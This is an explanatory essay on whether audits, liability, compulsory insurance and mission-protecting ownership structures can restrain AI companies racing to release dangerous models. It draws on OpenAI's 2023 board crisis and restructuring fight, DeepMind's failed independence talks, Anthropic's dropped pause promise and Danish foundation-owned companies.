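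Audits would address what companies know and report. The Korea Times opinion article *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) proposes rules modeled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. That law requires executives of listed companies to assess their companies' financial controls, and many of those companies must also have an independent auditor check them. An AI version would cover the most important safety controls. Anthropic has already given six outside researchers the same access as employees, but it did so voluntarily.

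In the example of the two companies whose leaders own no shares, trustworthy audits could remove the reason to rush by showing each company that the other was equally careful. But if the audits showed that one company really was more dangerous, they could strengthen the other's case for hurrying.

Gan is more pessimistic about audits. The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model, the Accord doesn't slow the race because each company still gains as much by going faster. If every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, they would offset part of the benefit by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. If they also coordinated their speed, it would fall to 4%.

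Liability changes how much a company gains from a risky release. Suppose a release earns a company $10 billion but might do $200 billion of damage to outsiders, which the company could afford to pay. Without liability, the company profits however likely the damage is. If it must pay for all the damage, the release stops being worthwhile at a 5% risk, just as it does for society. This holds whether the chief executive owns a tenth of the company or nothing, because the company pays. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) calculates how much liability would make waiting worthwhile again for a company in a race to AGI.

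However, liability works worst for the largest disasters. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition already gives companies a reason to prevent many ordinary accidents, but that companies neglect catastrophic risks, which could bankrupt them before they had paid their victims. Compulsory insurance would charge the company in advance. In the earlier example, a 3% chance of $6 trillion in harm would cost at least $180 billion to insure, far more than the $75 billion the release would add to the company's value, so the company would hold the model back. No private insurer could pay a claim of that size, so a government would probably have to set the charge, and it would need outside evaluators to estimate the risk.

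## What happened when mission structures were tested

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders who owned no shares in it. OpenAI's structure allowed this because the nonprofit controlled the business and shareholders could not vote out the nonprofit's directors. But Altman had his job back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

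OpenAI's announcement (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it hard for the directors to do their job, but it gave no examples. Sutskever had collected some in a 52-page memo for the three outside directors. He testified in a 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*) that he didn't send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

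Most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. They included her account of the safety review that Altman allegedly wanted to skip. Sutskever had not checked that account with the lawyer involved, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Tasha McCauley, one of the outside directors, testified that OpenAI's structure was meant to resist investor pressure, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). But it could do so only if executives kept the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

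### Five days in November

The dismissal put a large payout for employees at risk. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) relayed a report that the sale was now in doubt.

By Monday evening, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wanted the three outside directors to resign and bring Altman back. Sutskever had already changed sides. In the letter, employees called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and complained that the board had replaced Murati as interim chief executive within two days, as quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in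 Letter*.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the threat believable by offering jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Nadella's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company the day after the dismissal. Nadella later acknowledged offering to spend up to $29 billion on the move, according to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026). That was equal to a third of OpenAI's expected valuation, or about $38 million per employee. He denied demanding Altman's return.

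Microsoft also had a lot to lose. It had invested $13 billion, and a January 2023 memo to its own board had put its target return at $92 billion. Helen Toner, another outside director, testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" because it made the employees' threats more credible and gave Altman more leverage.

Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but didn't think these were among them. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), the remaining directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, but it did not go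 ahead.

Sutskever, who voted both to dismiss Altman and to reinstate him, said he had feared that the instability would destroy the company. Only one of the four directors, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the board. Nadella acknowledged rejecting some candidates for the new board and approving others, though its current chair, Bret Taylor, testified that the outgoing board technically made the appointments. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, was concerned that the new directors had less safety experience than the old ones.

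### Whether this was a test of profit against mission

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. After dozens of interviews and a review of more than 30,000 documents, the firm attributed it to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors. According to the summary that OpenAI published, the firm found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their powers but had not given Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

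The finding that safety was not the issue contradicts the common story of a cautious board trying to slow down a reckless chief executive. OpenAI had an interest in that finding and published only the summary. But the summary also says that the old board's public statement was accurate, which does not flatter Altman. McCauley and Toner had wider worries about oversight as AI became more powerful, but neither appears to have said that the board dismissed Altman to stop a particular release.

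The dismissal shows that directors without shares could lose the practical use of a legal power within a week, but not whether they would refuse a profitable but dangerous product. ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?* (2024) attributes the directors' defeat to the profit motive of investors such as Microsoft and Thrive. The timing of the share sale supports this explanation, as does the theory of superstakeholders, whose power comes from their ability to leave.

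The employees had other reasons to sign, though. Many trusted Altman, nobody had told them what he had done, and their employer seemed to be falling apart. They may also have found it hard to refuse once most of their colleagues had signed. Since 97% signed, there is no useful comparison between employees with many shares and those with few. The share sale went through the following February at the same $86 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024).

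Sutskever's vote against Altman is hard to explain by money. His stake was worth about $5 billion in November 2025, when OpenAI's valuation was about $500 billion. If he owned a similar percentage in 2023, he risked more than $800 million with that vote. He testified that he was not worried about losing it.

A better-prepared board might have won. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced. They could have collected firsthand evidence, found a permanent successor and explained themselves to Microsoft and the staff. But warning Microsoft would have given Altman's supporters time to organize, and if the board needed its largest supplier's consent to dismiss the chief executive, it was not fully in control.

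### The attempt to end nonprofit control

According to the journalist Keach Hagey, quoted by City Journal, the dismissal also led investors to refuse to put money into a business that could "self-destruct" so readily. On 27 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) set out a plan to turn the business into an ordinary public benefit corporation and the nonprofit into a well-funded charity without control of it. According to Not For Private Gain's *November Update*, the charity would have had no explicit role in AI safety.

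The nonprofit's directors were considering this plan, so the board responsible for protecting the mission could propose giving up its main means of doing so. The board was also under financial pressure. Drawing on press reports, *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) recounts that investors had given OpenAI two years to restructure, or their $6.6 billion would become debt. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment but said it could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year.

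Some opponents of OpenAI's restructuring plan were competitors. Musk was already suing, and Meta urged California's attorney general to block the conversion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI announces restructuring plan to create public benefit corporation, raise capital*. OpenAI could easily dismiss them as rivals, though their interests didn't make their arguments wrong.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports that Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, saw "red flags" in OpenAI's restructuring plan. He worried that a rich charity would serve as an excuse for the business to become a normal company. On 9 April 2025, a coalition of charities and labor leaders asked California to halt the restructuring. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025) also called for moving OpenAI's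 charitable assets to a nonprofit with a genuinely independent board.

*Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reports that more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees, sent another letter that month to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The letter, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, argued that OpenAI had never explained how giving up control would advance the nonprofit's purpose. The signatories also asked why safeguards that Altman had described to Congress as important in 2023 had become obstacles by 2024. They warned that the attorneys general would lose their power to protect the public if the plan went ahead.

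On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The company credited discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The outside campaign probably helped by giving the attorneys general legal arguments and public support, but only they could sue OpenAI on behalf of the charity's beneficiaries.

OpenAI disputed its critics' account of the original plan. Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) told California that the coalition's petition "advances serious misconceptions". But the letter also conceded that nonprofit oversight had put off investors, according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2025) said the new plan "might be a step in the right direction" and asked for details, many of which came with the settlement that October.

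The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors, and investors got shares without a profit cap. SoftBank then completed its investment even though the nonprofit was still in charge. Investors may have cared more about the cap than about control, or they may have expected the nonprofit to use that control with restraint.

The attorneys general had advantages over the directors of 2023. They had a year to examine the plan, could demand documents and did not depend on OpenAI for money or staff. A threat by employees to join Microsoft, like the one the directors faced, would not have weakened a state's legal claim. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, said, "We are not shy to go into the courtroom." OpenAI could still threaten to move. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California, though the company denied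 having plans to do so.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders secured a promise of an ethics board. Only after the sale did they seek further protection through a separate legal structure, which they spent years negotiating for. One option was a structure used by nonprofits. The founders argued that a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. In May 2021, Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal that Google had ended the talks.

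DeepMind's founders had almost no leverage. Google owned the whole company, and no charity, regulator or independent shareholder had a claim it could enforce. DeepMind also lost £477 million in 2019, and Google wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. The founders could have resigned, but they would have left behind the computers, the research and most of the staff. According to Olson, an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

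Google's commercial interest is an obvious explanation for its refusal, since it was paying for the research and had little reason to give up the results for nothing. It could also have believed that a large public company with experienced managers would supervise the technology better than its inventors would. Google owned DeepMind, so it did not have to show which reason mattered more.

The refusal left Google free to change its principles later, though it did not lead directly to a dangerous release. In February 2025 the company dropped a pledge not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Demis Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, so he may no longer have wanted the protection he had once sought. An independent body could have asked him why, and might have refused to agree to the change.

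### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. It committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures fell behind. The commitment applied regardless of what most competitors were doing, but it allowed exceptions in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state.

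Anthropic weakened the commitment in stages. In a 2024 version, it said that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In May 2025, about a week before releasing its first model under its third level of safeguards, it narrowed the range of security threats that those safeguards had to cover. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

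Anthropic still promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of planned safety work. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while its competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also argued that no developer could provide some of the protections it had planned for more dangerous models on its own, such as security against the most capable government hackers. It separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

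That is a reasonable argument against pausing in some circumstances. But a promise to pause only with a significant lead is weakest in a close race, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. If two equally advanced laboratories each made that promise, neither would have to pause, even if both thought their next models were dangerous.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told TIME that the change was further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that without firm thresholds, danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm. The newsletter Transformer titled its article on the policy *The end of voluntary pauses*.

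Anthropic had announced a $30 billion investment twelve days earlier, so it was not short of cash. Its need to keep up with competitors explains the change better, though that need was partly commercial because investors expected growth. Someone running the company with no stake in it might have made the same decision as someone who owned 2%.

The structure didn't prevent the change, because the policy belonged to the company. The earlier versions required the board's approval and consultation with the Trust, but consultation didn't give the Trust a veto. No objection from the trustees or account of their advice has become public. Directors chosen by the Trust also appear to have lacked a board majority until Vas Narasimhan joined in April. The Trust may have agreed with Kaplan, or it may have objected privately and lost.

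California's SB 53 would not have kept the promise in place either. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, but it can change the framework, and so drop a promise, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The old promise had never publicly forced Anthropic to pause, so nobody knows whether the company would have kept it at a high cost. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining for six weeks while its competitors were free to continue. It can evidently slow down without a binding promise, but outsiders can no longer expect it to do so in any particular situation. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly required the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

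### Companies that foundations own

Denmark has much longer experience with unusual company ownership. Foundations control many Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping company Maersk and the drug company Novo Nordisk. A Danish industrial foundation has no owners or members. Its founder permanently gives it shares in the company, and its directors must follow its charter, which usually requires them to look after the company and give surplus money to good causes.

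In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen and colleagues compared foundation-owned companies with others in Denmark. Foundations held larger stakes than other owners and were less likely to sell them. Their companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Campaigners for foundation ownership often cite research by Thomsen's group as showing that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of others. If the risk of failure or sale were constant, it would be about 1.3% a year for foundation-owned companies and 5.6% for the rest.

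Foundation ownership probably did not cause all of that difference. Founders tend to give away shares in companies that are already successful, and a founder who cares about the company's future may also have managed it more carefully. Foundation-owned companies do not seem to have survived by accepting poor returns, since Thomsen and Caspar Rose found in 2004 that those on the Copenhagen stock exchange did about as well as others.

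The Danish companies also had an outside enforcer, the Danish Business Authority, which supervises the foundations and can remove directors who fail in their duties. A foundation generally needs official permission to change the purpose in its charter. This oversight resembles the attorneys general's role at OpenAI, except that it is a permanent part of the system rather than a settlement with one company.

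Even these foundations have made concessions to raise capital. Until 2007, Carlsberg's foundation had to own at least 51% of the brewer's shares. That year it changed its charter so that it could own as little as 25%, as long as it kept 51% of the votes. Carlsberg then sold new shares to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. The foundation gave up part of its claim on the profits but kept control, much as OpenAI's nonprofit did in 2025.

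### How Novo Nordisk's owner replaced its board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its control of Novo Nordisk in October 2025. The company, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, had lost ground to its American competitor Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen sharply. The foundation wanted to replace more directors than the board would accept. The chair, Helge Lund, and six other independent directors then announced they would leave.

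Shareholders elected their replacements on 14 November, 24 days after the announcement. The new chair was Lars Rebien Sørensen, who led the foundation and had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive for 16 years. Other investors could do little about it, because the foundation's holding company had about 77% of the votes with only about 28% of the shares.

Unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, the foundation had a successor ready who knew the company well. It was also replacing the board rather than a popular chief executive, and no competitor had offered to hire the entire staff. A drug company keeps its patents and factories when employees leave, while an AI company depends more on a few hundred researchers whom its rivals would hire immediately.

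The holding company of Novo's foundation also had more than €20 billion of investments outside the Novo companies. In 2024 it bought Catalent, a drug manufacturer, for $16.5 billion and sold three of Catalent's factories to Novo Nordisk for $11 billion. Novo Nordisk got the production capacity it needed from its controlling owner, without having to offer new investors any influence.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation intervened because the company was losing commercially, and it wanted the company to respond faster to the market. The episode shows that a charitable owner can take control, but not that it would sacrifice profit. The foundation's charter requires it to provide a stable basis for the Novo companies as well as support science and humanitarian work, so it has little reason to oppose the company's commercial interests. A foundation would face a harder choice if it had to stop its company's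 best-selling product because of a risk to strangers.

### Ben & Jerry's

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's is closer to that situation. When Unilever bought it for $326 million in 2000, the sale agreement created an independent board with primary responsibility for the brand's social mission. Unilever controlled the company's finances and operations. The agreement did not make clear who had the final say on decisions that involved both the social mission and the business.

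In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. In response, several American states sold or restricted their investments in its parent company, Unilever. In June 2022 Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business to a local manufacturer, which kept the ice cream on sale there. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued, but a judge refused to block the deal because the board had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The two sides settled that December.

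The board had a real contract and enough money to go to court, so its position was stronger than DeepMind's. But Unilever owned the business and was able to complete the sale before a judge considered the matter. A safety board that had to sue to stop an AI release would have the same difficulty, and a court might be even less willing to decide a technical dispute within a few days.

The conflict continued after the settlement. In November 2024 the board sued Unilever again, accusing it of preventing Ben & Jerry's from speaking out in support of Palestinian refugees. Unilever separated its ice cream business into the Magnum Ice Cream Company in 2025. That December, Magnum introduced new rules for the independent board, including a nine-year limit on service that forced out the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. Magnum presented the changes as good governance, and an audit it had commissioned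 had criticized the controls at the brand's charitable foundation. Mittal's supporters saw the changes as an attempt to silence the board.

Fried and Reiter treat Ben & Jerry's as a warning about giving guardians too much power. Critics of AI companies may draw the opposite lesson, that guardians have too little power when someone else controls the business. Both readings are plausible, because the board took a position on a bitter political conflict about which reasonable customers disagreed, and the owner found ways around the board's contractual rights.

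### Which features went with survival

These cases are too few and too different for a statistical test, and some are famous because something went wrong. Still, guardians did better when someone outside the company could enforce its purpose, when they had money that did not depend on the decision, and when the company did not urgently need new investors.

| Case | Outside enforcement | Guardians' independent money | Company's need for capital | Outcome |
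| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Attorneys general, who played no visible part | Little | Very high | Directors reversed the dismissal |
| OpenAI, 2024–2025 | Attorneys general | Little | Very high | Nonprofit control survived, but the profit cap did not |
| DeepMind | None | None | High, met by Google | No independence |
| Anthropic's pause promise | None that could preserve it | Trustees had no shares, but no fund of their own either | Very high | The company dropped it |
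| Danish foundation-owned companies | State supervision | Often substantial | Usually modest | Long survival on average |
| Novo Nordisk, 2025 | State supervision | More than €20 billion outside Novo | Modest | The foundation replaced most of the board |
| Ben & Jerry's | Courts, through a contract | Limited | Low, met by Unilever | The owner worked around the board |

OpenAI comes closest to having outside enforcement, and Anthropic has nothing equivalent. The attorneys general have already made OpenAI change course once, but they don't supervise it closely. They could act more easily over a breach of their conditions than over a safety judgment that turned out to be wrong.

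Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has guardians like Novo's. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so to fund the company through a long pause, it would have to sell OpenAI shares just as the pause was making them less valuable. Anthropic's Trust does not have this problem, but it could not lend the company a billion dollars or pay its researchers to stay.

AI companies differ from the Danish ones most in how much capital they need. A brewery can pay for new equipment out of several years' profits, whereas OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in 2026. Anyone who provides that much money can ask for changes to the structure in return, as investors did in 2024, and a company that needed less could more easily refuse.

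Anthropic's listing may have strengthened its position with investors for a while, because it raised enough money to turn down an investor who demands a weaker Trust. But its computing bills are so large that if revenue falls short, it may have to raise money again from investors who know how much it needs them.
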